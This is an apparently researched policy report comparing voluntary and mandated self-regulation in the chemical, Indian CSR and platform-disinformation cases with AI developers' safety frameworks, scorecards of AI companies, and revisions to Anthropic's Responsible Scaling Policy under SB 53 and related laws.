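In the 1980s an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable view of the American chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Polls showed that people living away from chemical plants blamed the industry as a whole rather than particular companies. In October 1989 the main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

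The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no pollution limits. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but chose its own target and methods. Once a year it graded its own progress and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. Nobody outside the company had to check the grade. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

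*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of the chemical industry's voluntary programme reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. It used the yearly reports on toxic releases that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

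King and Lenox weighted emissions of each chemical by its toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted for as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Large factories emit more than small ones, so they scored each factory by how far its weighted emissions were above or below the level they estimated was normal for its size and line of business. They measured a company's improvement as the yearly change in the average score of its factories.

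Companies that polluted heavily for their industry were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was small, at 0.045 points a year on a measure whose standard deviation was about 0.4. When King and Lenox controlled for every lasting difference between firms, members still improved more slowly, but the result was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care didn't speed up its members' progress, but only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

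The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. In one of King and Lenox's models, the yearly rate of reduction rose after 1989 by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. Someone looking only at members would have seen pollution fall and might have credited the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may still have helped by drawing public attention to the companies outside it.

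The comparison is imperfect because members may have reported their emissions more fully than others, which would make them look dirtier at the start, and because factories in the same category can make different products. The statistical models explain only a small part of why some firms improved more than others. The study also doesn't cover accidents or worker safety, which the codes addressed.

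The industry later added third-party verification and a system for disciplining members that broke the rules, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. One of the two researchers writes there that his more recent research suggests these changes helped. This fits the view that promises need penalties behind them. But the industry changed the programme's leadership at about the same time, so the improvement may have had more than one cause.

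### Promises made under inspection

Responsible Care is an example of what can happen when nobody checks whether companies keep their promises. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies keep them in an industry that regulators already inspect. The study covers American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to police their own compliance.

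Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. These results are compatible because the threat comes before the commitment and the monitoring comes after it. A manager who volunteers probably intends to do the work, and inspection gives her a reason to continue. A manager who signs under threat of a penalty may do so only to end the pressure.

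Plants with a poor compliance record, which most needed to improve, were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on an organisation's willingness to do the right thing but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

Regulators don't choose plants to inspect at random, and plants choose whether to commit, so some of these differences may come from the kind of plant involved. If the findings apply to AI, they support Europe's approach, which includes powers of inspection, over California's. They also give some reason to doubt pledges that companies made mainly to please a government threatening to act.

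### A legal minimum for social spending

The closest test of whether a legal minimum becomes a target comes from India. Section 135 of the Companies Act of 2013 applied to companies with a net worth of at least 5 billion rupees (about $77 million), sales of at least 10 billion rupees, or a net profit of at least 50 million rupees (about $770,000). From the financial year ending in March 2015, these companies had to spend at least 2 percent of their average profit over the previous three years on social causes, such as education, health or the environment, or explain why they hadn't. Each board also had to adopt and publicise a policy on this spending and make sure the company followed it.

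That last duty is much like SB 53's rule on safety frameworks. A company in breach owed only 10,000 rupees for the first day and 1,000 for each day after that, or less than $6,000 for a full year. Each responsible officer faced the same fine.

In *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, Dharmapala and Khanna (2016) first compared companies covered by the rule with companies below the thresholds, using data on nearly 4,000 firms from 2012 to 2015. The share of covered firms that reported any social spending rose by about 33 percentage points relative to the others. Some of the rise may have come from companies that were already giving but had not reported it, because most companies didn't have to disclose this spending before 2015 and the researchers counted missing figures as zero. Among firms that did publish figures, spending still rose by about 15 percent of the earlier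 average.

The researchers had better data for the biggest companies, because India's securities regulator had required the largest 100 to disclose their spending a year before the rule took effect. They grouped the 55 profitable firms with complete figures by how much each had spent before the rule required it.

| Spending in the year before the rule | Firms | Average share of profit, before and after | Total spending, before and after |
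|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 percent | 45 | 0.8 percent, then 1.5 percent | 14.1 billion rupees, then 22.6 billion |
| 2 percent or more | 10 | 2.7 percent, then 2.2 percent | 16.4 billion rupees, then 13 billion |

The low spenders nearly doubled their share, and the high spenders cut most of their spending above the minimum. Companies clustered tightly at 2 percent, after varying widely the year before. The rule raised total spending among the 55 firms from 30.6 billion to 35.6 billion rupees, even though the most generous companies cut back. Dharmapala and Khanna (2018), the published version, also reports the increase among low spenders and the decrease among high spenders.

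The total rose because low spenders far outnumbered high spenders. The 45 low spenders each added about 190 million rupees on average, while the 10 high spenders each cut about 340 million. With ten of each and the same average changes, the total would have fallen. Whether a legal minimum raises the overall level therefore depends on how many companies start below it and how large they are. This matters for AI because the leading developers were already publishing frameworks before the statutes required them.

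The comparison covers only ten companies and has no control group, because the rule applied to every large firm. Companies that spend an unusually large amount one year often spend less the next for ordinary reasons. To test for this, Dharmapala and Khanna looked at firms that had initially spent between 1 and 2 percent. The typical firm in the sample had spent about 1 percent, so this group should have cut its spending if companies were just returning to normal, but its spending rose by about 0.4 percentage points. The test is weaker evidence about the ten high spenders, some of which may have had an unusual year, but a return to normal wouldn't explain why so many firms ended up at exactly 2 percent.

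A later study, Rajgopal and Tantri's *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2023), also found that companies that had given voluntarily reduced their spending once the rule applied to them. The size of the cut is uncertain. Columbia Business School, where Rajgopal teaches, reports a 67 percent fall, a figure from an earlier draft, but the total for the ten high spenders in the table fell by about 21 percent.

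Rajgopal and Tantri's explanation is that giving to good causes no longer set a company apart from its rivals once the law required everyone to give. Companies that had given voluntarily then spent more on advertising, probably to make up for the loss. One executive told the Guardian that charitable giving had been "a big reputation builder" but "now it's just about legal compliance". Another, quoted in a Columbia Business School research brief, said that most boards no longer discussed what they did and instead asked whether it counted under the law.

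These remarks fit two of the mechanisms, crowding out and the legal minimum becoming the target. If its safety framework no longer set it apart, an AI developer would likewise have to stand out in some other way, perhaps by publishing more than the law requires, or stop trying to.

Low spenders raised their spending by billions of rupees, even though the law's maximum fine was trivial for companies of their size and they could avoid it by giving an acceptable explanation. The expected fine alone gave them almost no reason to spend more. Having to explain themselves publicly, the board's formal responsibility and the wish to stay on good terms with the government may all have mattered more. Two years after the rule took effect, however, 37 of India's 100 largest companies still spent less than the required 2 percent, according to Columbia Business School.

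### A duty to report, with no duty to act

India's rule set a level of spending, although companies could spend less if they explained why. Most of SB 53 only requires disclosure, so a directive the EU adopted in 2014 is a better comparison. It required large listed companies to publish an annual report on non-financial matters, starting with the 2017 financial year, but didn't set how much they had to do about those matters.

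Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann (2022), in *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate*, found that companies covered by the European Union's directive on corporate social responsibility (CSR) reporting increased their social and environmental activities, and began doing so before the duty to report applied. A company that knows it will have to describe its record in three years has a good reason to improve it first, because a report showing little activity would look bad.

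This is the most encouraging result here for the designers of the American AI laws, since it suggests that disclosure can change conduct without any rule on what the conduct should be. However, outsiders learn about a company's social activities largely from what the company publishes, so a law that makes companies publish more can make them appear to do more even if their conduct hasn't changed. Emissions and spending are harder to inflate this way than descriptions of policies and programmes.

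The timing also affects how to measure the effects of the AI laws. A study that compared 2025 with 2026 would miss some of SB 53's effect, because it would count whatever companies changed between the bill's first drafts and its start date as part of the baseline. The same problem will arise in Illinois, where the first audits are due in 2028 and companies have good reason to put their records in order before then.

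### A technology code that gained legal force

Online platforms changed their commitments in the opposite direction shortly before a law took effect. The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation began in 2018 as a voluntary agreement, and 34 organisations signed a stronger version in June 2022. Its 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures, covered areas such as fact-checking, political advertising and researchers' access to data. Each signatory chose which measures to accept.

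The drafters always meant the code to become part of the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. When X, formerly Twitter, left the code in 2023, Thierry Breton, then the responsible European commissioner, answered that fighting disinformation would soon be a legal obligation for X anyway (eucrim, *Signatories and Commission Assess Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation*). The remaining signatories began bringing the code under the Act in October 2024 (Hermanns, 2025, *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*). The Commission approved the change in February 2025, with effect from 1 July.

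The text of the disinformation code hardly changed. Transparency Centre's *Discover the Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, on the code's website, mentions only technical amendments and small edits to the preamble. Signing remained voluntary but carried more legal weight. The European Commission explained that full adherence could now count as a suitable way for a very large platform to reduce its risks, and that independent auditors would check each year whether platforms had kept their commitments.

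In January 2025, just before the conversion, the platforms submitted new lists of the measures they accepted. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compared these with the 2022 lists and found that the number of accepted measures across eleven services had fallen by 31 percent, from 845 to 581. The organisation is a non-profit that has itself signed the code, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its counts come from the platforms' own documents.

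| Company | Services counted | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | LinkedIn, Bing Search, Microsoft Advertising | 223 | 101 | −55 percent |
| TikTok | TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37 percent |
| Google | YouTube, Google Search, Google Advertising | 216 | 155 | −28 percent |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger | 292 | 253 | −13 percent |

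Platforms cut measures supporting fact-checkers the most, by 64 percent, followed by those on political advertising (55 percent) and on helping researchers (52 percent). Every platform withdrew from a commitment to fund and work with an independent body that would vet researchers who wanted data. The platforms kept most of their commitments on running and monitoring the code itself, such as attending meetings and filing reports, but dropped many that would have given outsiders money, data or a say.

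Some of the stated reasons suggest that the law played a part. LinkedIn gave up measures on media literacy and safe design because of "auditing challenges", saying that such terms were too vague. This closely matches what the theory of promising less predicts. LinkedIn also said that the fact-checking measures were out of proportion to its risks, although its 2024 risk assessment rated election misinformation as a high risk.

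Other reasons had little to do with audits. Google and TikTok no longer accepted political advertising or planned to stop, and argued that the measures on it didn't apply to them. Politics had changed too. On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced the end of Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States, and Meta warned that it might review its European commitments as well. No similar group of platforms kept a purely voluntary code, so nobody can say how much these platforms would have cut without the conversion.

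TikTok kept certain fact-checking commitments on the condition that similar services did the same. A code that let each company choose its own measures couldn't solve this collective-action problem.

Fewer commitments also do not prove worse conduct. TikTok withdrew from every measure on political advertising but said it would try to keep publishing figures on how it enforced its ban. LinkedIn's 2024 assessment described work with outside fact-checkers, which the company could have continued after it dropped the commitment. Democracy Reporting International cites earlier reviews that found platforms had only partly kept the promises they made in 2022, so some of the withdrawn measures may have changed little in practice.

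Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part* reported that all the major platforms except X agreed to the converted code. Signatories still publish reports under it, and Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* (2026) describes the latest round. Auditors can now test the remaining promises, which they could not do in 2022. The public is better off only if 581 audited promises do more good than 845 unaudited ones, which can't be determined from the counts alone.

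### How far these cases apply to AI

The closest resemblance to AI regulation is that companies write their own plans. Chemical companies set their own pollution targets, Indian boards wrote their own spending policies, and platforms picked measures from a list, much as a large AI developer writes its own framework under SB 53. In the chemical industry, this freedom produced no detectable benefit without outside checks. The disinformation code let platforms reduce their exposure to audits by promising less, and a developer in California can weaken its framework in the same way, by committing to less.

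AI has far fewer companies than the chemical industry, which could make self-regulation easier. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a body that American nuclear plant operators run to inspect one another. They cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, and regulation limited the competition between them. It could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant. In one of those cases, the commission ordered a shutdown.

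Frontier AI has few companies but lacks the other two conditions. Developers compete intensely, and none of the American state laws lets an authority shut down a model because an industry body has found it unsafe. The EU's AI Office comes closest to the commission's role.

The measurements in these studies are the hardest part to apply to AI. A factory emits a known quantity of chemicals every year, and a company's accounts record what it gave to charity. But a catastrophe caused by AI may never happen, and a year without one is very little evidence of how carefully companies behaved. Similarly, King and Lenox left chemical accidents out of their study because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a firm.

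If each of five developers had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, the chance of a decade without one would be 61 percent. A law that halved each developer's risk would be very successful, yet it would raise that chance only to 78 percent. A decade without a catastrophe would be the most likely result either way, so nobody could tell from the record whether the law had worked. These figures are invented, but any realistic numbers would lead to the same difficulty.

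Researchers can count other things, such as how many tests a developer runs, how long it spends on them, or how often outside experts take part. These measure effort, which can increase without making anyone safer. They can also be hard to compare across companies. King and Lenox could rank chemical companies only because a federal law already required every sizeable factory to report the same substances in the same units. SB 53 sets no common tests or units for risk assessments, so outsiders may be unable to tell which of two compliant companies was more careful.

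## Scorecards of how well AI companies keep their promises

Developers don't report their safety work in common units, so outsiders who want to compare them have to build their own measures. One team of academics checked whether companies had kept their 2023 promises to the White House. A risk-management non-profit scored the text of safety frameworks, and an advocacy organisation asked experts to grade companies' safety work as a whole. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places in all three exercises. How much readers can infer from these rankings about the companies' conduct, or about the effect of pledges and laws, depends on what the scorers gave points for.

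### The White House pledges, point by point

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from the wording of the commitments. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, for 480 scores in total. Fifteen of the companies signed in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. A company got a 1 if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and a 0 otherwise. Press reports, leaks and outside analyses didn't count.

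Two researchers each scored every pair independently. They agreed on 363 pairs (76 percent), and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused many of the disagreements. For example, companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams without explaining what that would involve. The researchers decided that a company had to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection passed.

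OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent, ahead of Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 percent. The average was about 53 percent, although the conference abstract by Wang and colleagues gives 52. Companies did worst on keeping model weights secure, averaging 17 percent in the abstract and 23 percent in the detailed table. Counting Palantir as zero in the abstract's figure would produce this difference, since the table gives it full marks by default because the researchers didn't consider it a frontier developer.

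Securing model weights matters because a thief could use them to run a model without its developer's safeguards. The average score of 17 percent depends partly on what companies documented. One indicator covers the companies' promise to establish "a robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to catch employees who might steal or leak the weights. To get the point, a company's documents had to show that it ran such a programme for its models or AI services.

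Anthropic got the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned an insider-threat programme, and Palantir got it by default. The other 14 companies got zero. Meta had said it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it was doing so. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce offered related security services to customers but hadn't clearly said they protected their own models in the same way. Google and Microsoft had published nothing that connected such a programme to their models. The researchers did not report evidence that any of the 14 companies lacked a programme.

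Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the commitment on public reporting required disclosure, and that a company may have security reasons for staying quiet. A company that never mentions its excellent programme gets the same zero as a company with no programme. The zero is a fair judgement that outsiders can't verify whether the company kept its promise, but it doesn't establish that the company broke it.

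The public-reporting commitment is a better test, because a company that promised to publish something and didn't has not done what it promised. Companies averaged 64 percent across its seven indicators. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps market them. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published safety evaluations that the researchers accepted as covering severe dangers. Microsoft had published evaluations of its Phi-4 model but lost the point because they didn't cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The pledge let companies hold back results that would be irresponsible to publish, so some of the 11 companies that scored zero on this indicator may not have broken their promise. Even so, this is probably the study's best evidence that companies delivered less than they had promised.

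A point can also be weak evidence that a company kept its promise. The highest average, 92 percent, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, largely because the researchers gave full marks to most companies whose main models produced neither. Among the eight companies whose main models produced either, the average was 84 percent. Every company got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because all 16 belonged to the same government consortium.

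Companies earned some points for work that predated the 2023 pledge. Two of Meta's points, for climate change research and AI education, rest on company announcements from 2022. Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on a source from 2019. These companies may well have kept their word, but the pledge can't have caused what they were already doing.

The same problem affects the comparison between early and late signatories. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would explain why those companies signed early. The study didn't score companies that had signed nothing, or the signatories' conduct before July 2023. Either comparison would have helped show what companies would have done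 without the pledge.

### What safety frameworks commit companies to

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates what companies have promised, not whether they keep their promises. In July 2025 it released ratings based on 65 criteria, which Semafor covered in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). That December, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the 12 frameworks that companies had published following the Seoul commitments. They ignored system cards and research papers, reasoning that a framework is a formal commitment while the other documents may describe something a company did once.

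The 65 criteria adapt risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A framework can score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, and a commitment worded "we may consider" scores lower than one worded "we will".

One criterion is whether a company's framework describes, at least in words, the maximum risk the company will accept in each area. Meta scored 75 percent because it listed the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI scored 50 percent because it gave a figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but set no limit for the risk of losing control of a model. Google DeepMind scored 10 percent for referring to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

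Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere had the lowest, 8 percent, and the median was 18. A company that adopted the 12 companies' best provision on each criterion would have scored 54 percent. So companies could promise far more than they do by using provisions that already exist, although a provision that works at one company might not work at another.

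Some gaps were almost universal:

- Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified, and the other three scored no more than 10 percent.
- The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent.
- Seven companies made no commitment to internal audits of how they managed AI risk.
- None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

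These scores are low partly because the standard is high. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational and note that other industries have had decades to develop their practices. Anthropic's 34 percent therefore doesn't contradict the 80 percent it got from Wang and colleagues. They scored the company against a much looser pledge and asked only whether it had published evidence of meeting each part.

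A good score doesn't show that a company's procedures work or that it follows them. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24 percent after SaferAI helped write its framework. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that the researchers considered to be at the frontier. One explanation they offer is that companies with less advanced models face less pressure to carry out what they write, which makes ambitious promises easier to make. That would fit the theory that companies promise less when a promise is more likely to have negative consequences for them.

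Vague wording also makes a framework harder to enforce under SB 53. SaferAI rated the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, written before SB 53 was signed, so the ratings are most useful as a baseline. Rating the current frameworks against the same criteria could show whether companies have strengthened or weakened their written promises since the law took effect, though not whether they have become more careful.

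The clearest breaches were by companies that the ratings leave out. Six signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had promised to publish a framework but had not done so.

### Grades for overall safety practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports and safety benchmarks. It also sent the companies a survey, which Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer.

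Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F against fixed standards. Each expert graded only the areas within their expertise and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then averaged the six area scores, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth 0. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December, a month before SB 53 took effect.

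| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, December 2025 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | F | D− |
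| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | Not included | F (0.33) | Not included | F |

Some of these changes mean very little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03. DeepSeek scored 0.37 in the summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), then 1.02 and then 0.47, but its safety work is unlikely to have nearly tripled and then halved within a year. The institute also added a reviewer and two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, between the last two editions. xAI may have fallen partly because it did not answer the survey, but the reviewers also criticised it over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to create sexual images of children.

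The grades for safety frameworks are the most relevant to SB 53. Among the five American-owned companies, Anthropic and Meta improved, Google DeepMind and xAI got worse, and OpenAI stayed the same. Anthropic's grade rose even though reviewers criticised it and three rivals for weakening their pause pledges. Alibaba Cloud also improved, although it had not published a framework, because reviewers credited it for its dedicated safety team. These grades show no clear effect from the law, but any benefit to companies that prepared for it in 2025 would already have been reflected in their December grades.

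The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so it is not a neutral observer. The press release for the December edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, complaining that American AI companies are less regulated than restaurants. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, several of the reviewers share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI.

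Three of the ten indicators in the information-sharing area also reflect the institute's views. A company can earn credit for answering the institute's survey, for its stance on AI safety laws, and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, these three would make up 5 percent of the overall grade, or about 0.2 points. That could change the order of companies with similar scores, but it couldn't explain the gap of more than two points between Anthropic and Mistral.

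Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-source efforts like its own. It publishes its model weights, so businesses that use its models can adapt them and add whatever safety controls they need. The objection is fair for at least one indicator, which rewards developers for preventing users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning. A company that publishes its weights can hardly prevent this. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also publish the weights of many of their models, and both scored more than twice as high as Mistral. Publishing weights also doesn't stop a company from publishing a safety framework, as Mistral had promised to do.

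Like Wang and colleagues, the institute could judge only what it could see. It left out the protection of model weights because companies seldom disclose it, so saying nothing on the subject does not lower a company's score in the index. The White House study gave companies a zero for saying nothing, but neither approach measures how well a company protects its weights.

### Do companies under stricter law score better?

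The July grades allow a rough comparison of companies under different laws. The five American-owned companies average 1.78 points, the three Chinese companies average 0.74, and Mistral, the only company based in the European Union, scored 0.33. The European Union has the most demanding of the laws compared earlier, and the institute calls Mistral's last place "European dissonance". Taken at face value, the figures suggest that strict law doesn't improve safety or even reduces it.

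The comments on the Chinese companies seem to support the same conclusion. The institute says of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek alike that deferring entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" on existential safety. It also attributes their ratings largely to China's regulatory environment rather than to their own safety leadership. This resembles the theory that a legal minimum becomes the target, but that theory is about companies that would have done more if the law had left the decision to them, and nothing in the index shows that these companies would have.

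The comparison with Mistral is weaker still, because the three highest-scoring companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also offer their models in Europe and have duties under both the AI Act and Californian law. The institute also stopped collecting evidence two months before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers, so the index was too early to show whether enforcement makes companies comply.

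The reviewers' evidence may also understate compliance with European rules. Companies that sign the Code of Practice give their frameworks to the AI Office, while SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs. A company could therefore meet its European duties with a detailed document that the reviewers never saw. It isn't publicly known whether Mistral has done so.

Even without these problems, nine companies would be too few to separate the effect of European law from everything else particular to Mistral, the only European company. The scores of American-owned companies range from 0.65 to 2.66, a spread of about 2 points, which is larger than the gap of about 1.5 between their average and Mistral's score. Mistral also differs from Anthropic in its size, its revenue, the ability of its models and its decision to publish their weights, and the reviewers say its leaders play down the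 risks of frontier AI. The institute deliberately included at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, so Mistral's location may have helped it into the index when a similar American company would have been left out.

Following the same companies over time avoids some of these difficulties, since a company's home country and founders don't change between editions. Anthropic's score barely changed over the last three editions, at 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI's score rose from 2.10 to 2.31 and Google DeepMind's from 1.76 to 2.08. In those months the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began and California passed SB 53, so the companies may have been preparing for the new laws. But Cumming reports that the December edition was the first for which five leading companies answered the survey, and reviewers with more information might have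 given higher grades for unchanged work. Both companies' scores then fell slightly in the first edition after SB 53 took effect.

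## How company pledges changed as the laws arrived

Most changes to a company's safety framework don't show up in its grades. The framework documents show more, and their dates let readers compare each revision with the laws of the time. Between 2024 and 2026, the leading developers added many commitments to their frameworks but weakened or dropped their pause pledges. Some of that weakening came well before SB 53.

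| Date | Law | Company documents |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | California's governor had vetoed SB 1047 the month before | Anthropic widens a clause that lets it lower its safeguards if rivals lack equivalent ones |
| April 2025 | No American state has a frontier safety statute | OpenAI revises its framework and leaves room to adjust its requirements to what competitors do |
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | xAI replaces some firm wording with discretionary wording |
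| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, and SB 53 is about to take effect | Anthropic publishes a separate framework for SB 53. xAI revises its framework |
| 24 February 2026 | SB 53 has been in force for less than eight weeks | Anthropic drops its pause pledge |
| 2 April 2026 | New York's governor had signed the amended RAISE Act six days earlier | Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in some other cases |
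| June and July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs the law that requires audits | xAI revises its framework again |
| August 2026 | The European Commission's enforcement powers begin | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| September 2026 | Congress has still passed no frontier AI law | Six companies sign a new joint pledge at the White House |

### Anthropic's two documents

The Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic wrote for SB 53 covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It describes how the company sorts models into tiers of ability, what safeguards it applies, how it protects model weights and how it responds to incidents. California can penalise Anthropic for not following the framework, while the older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

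The two documents have since come to cover different subjects. When Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy in February 2026, it removed radiological and nuclear risks and all references to cyber operations, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. (The old policy had treated cyber operations as an ability that Anthropic was still assessing, not as a full category.) The compliance framework covers all of these subjects.

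Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, a much higher bar than SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it handles statutory definitions in separate compliance documents.

This division between the voluntary and binding documents is probably the law's clearest effect on Anthropic's paperwork. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced changes in the safety frameworks of seven developers and found that Anthropic had moved its commitments on security audits from the voluntary document to the binding compliance framework. The move could make these commitments stronger, because a public authority can now enforce them. However, Anthropic's announcement of the new policy never connected the two documents,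 so its readers wouldn't know where the commitments had gone.

Changes to the compliance framework are also harder to track. Its changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the website that hosts the framework, so outsiders can't check the company's summary of what changed. This matters because if the threat of fines led a company to promise less, the weaker promises would appear in its compliance framework.

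### What version 3.0 changed

Under the old policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model at a given level of ability until the required safeguards were ready, which implied that it would pause if they were late. Version 3.0 splits these measures into a list of what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to promote the recommendations but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

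| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are not ready | Pause development and release | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Anthropic must have them | Anthropic must keep them or improve on them |
| Security strong enough to stop state-level thieves from taking model weights | Anthropic must have it at higher levels of ability | A recommendation for the whole industry |
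| Models that automate AI research | At the level of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic must make a case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | The threshold is now a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one, and the safety case is an industry recommendation |
| Public reporting | Overviews of reports on models' abilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a public roadmap of safety goals |

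The Risk Reports go beyond system cards, which describe a single model at release. A Risk Report must assess the overall risk from all of Anthropic's public models and from any internal model that poses significant extra risk. It must also explain why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic relies on the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers already create, its board and the trust that oversees the company must both approve the report.

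Outside reviewers must examine a report only if it covers a model above the new research threshold and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The roadmap's goals are not binding. Anthropic publicly grades its own progress towards them and says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it expects to miss it.

Anthropic still promises to delay under two conditions. If it is about to have a model above the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will hold back until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

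Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals are all close to such a model, and that only one rival can make a strong case for its safety. The first promise doesn't apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second doesn't apply because the other rival is careless. In a close race, where restraint would be most valuable, a single careless competitor is therefore enough to free Anthropic from both promises. Neither promise applies below the research threshold.

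Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) softened this slightly in April by stating that the company would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases that the two promises don't cover. Anthropic called the revisions mostly clarifications. This statement gives outsiders little to hold the company to, because a promise to consider something is very hard to break.

### Anthropic's reasons, and the case for and against

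Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic called this a collective-action problem. It gave up the pledge before competition had made it impossible to keep, saying the situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

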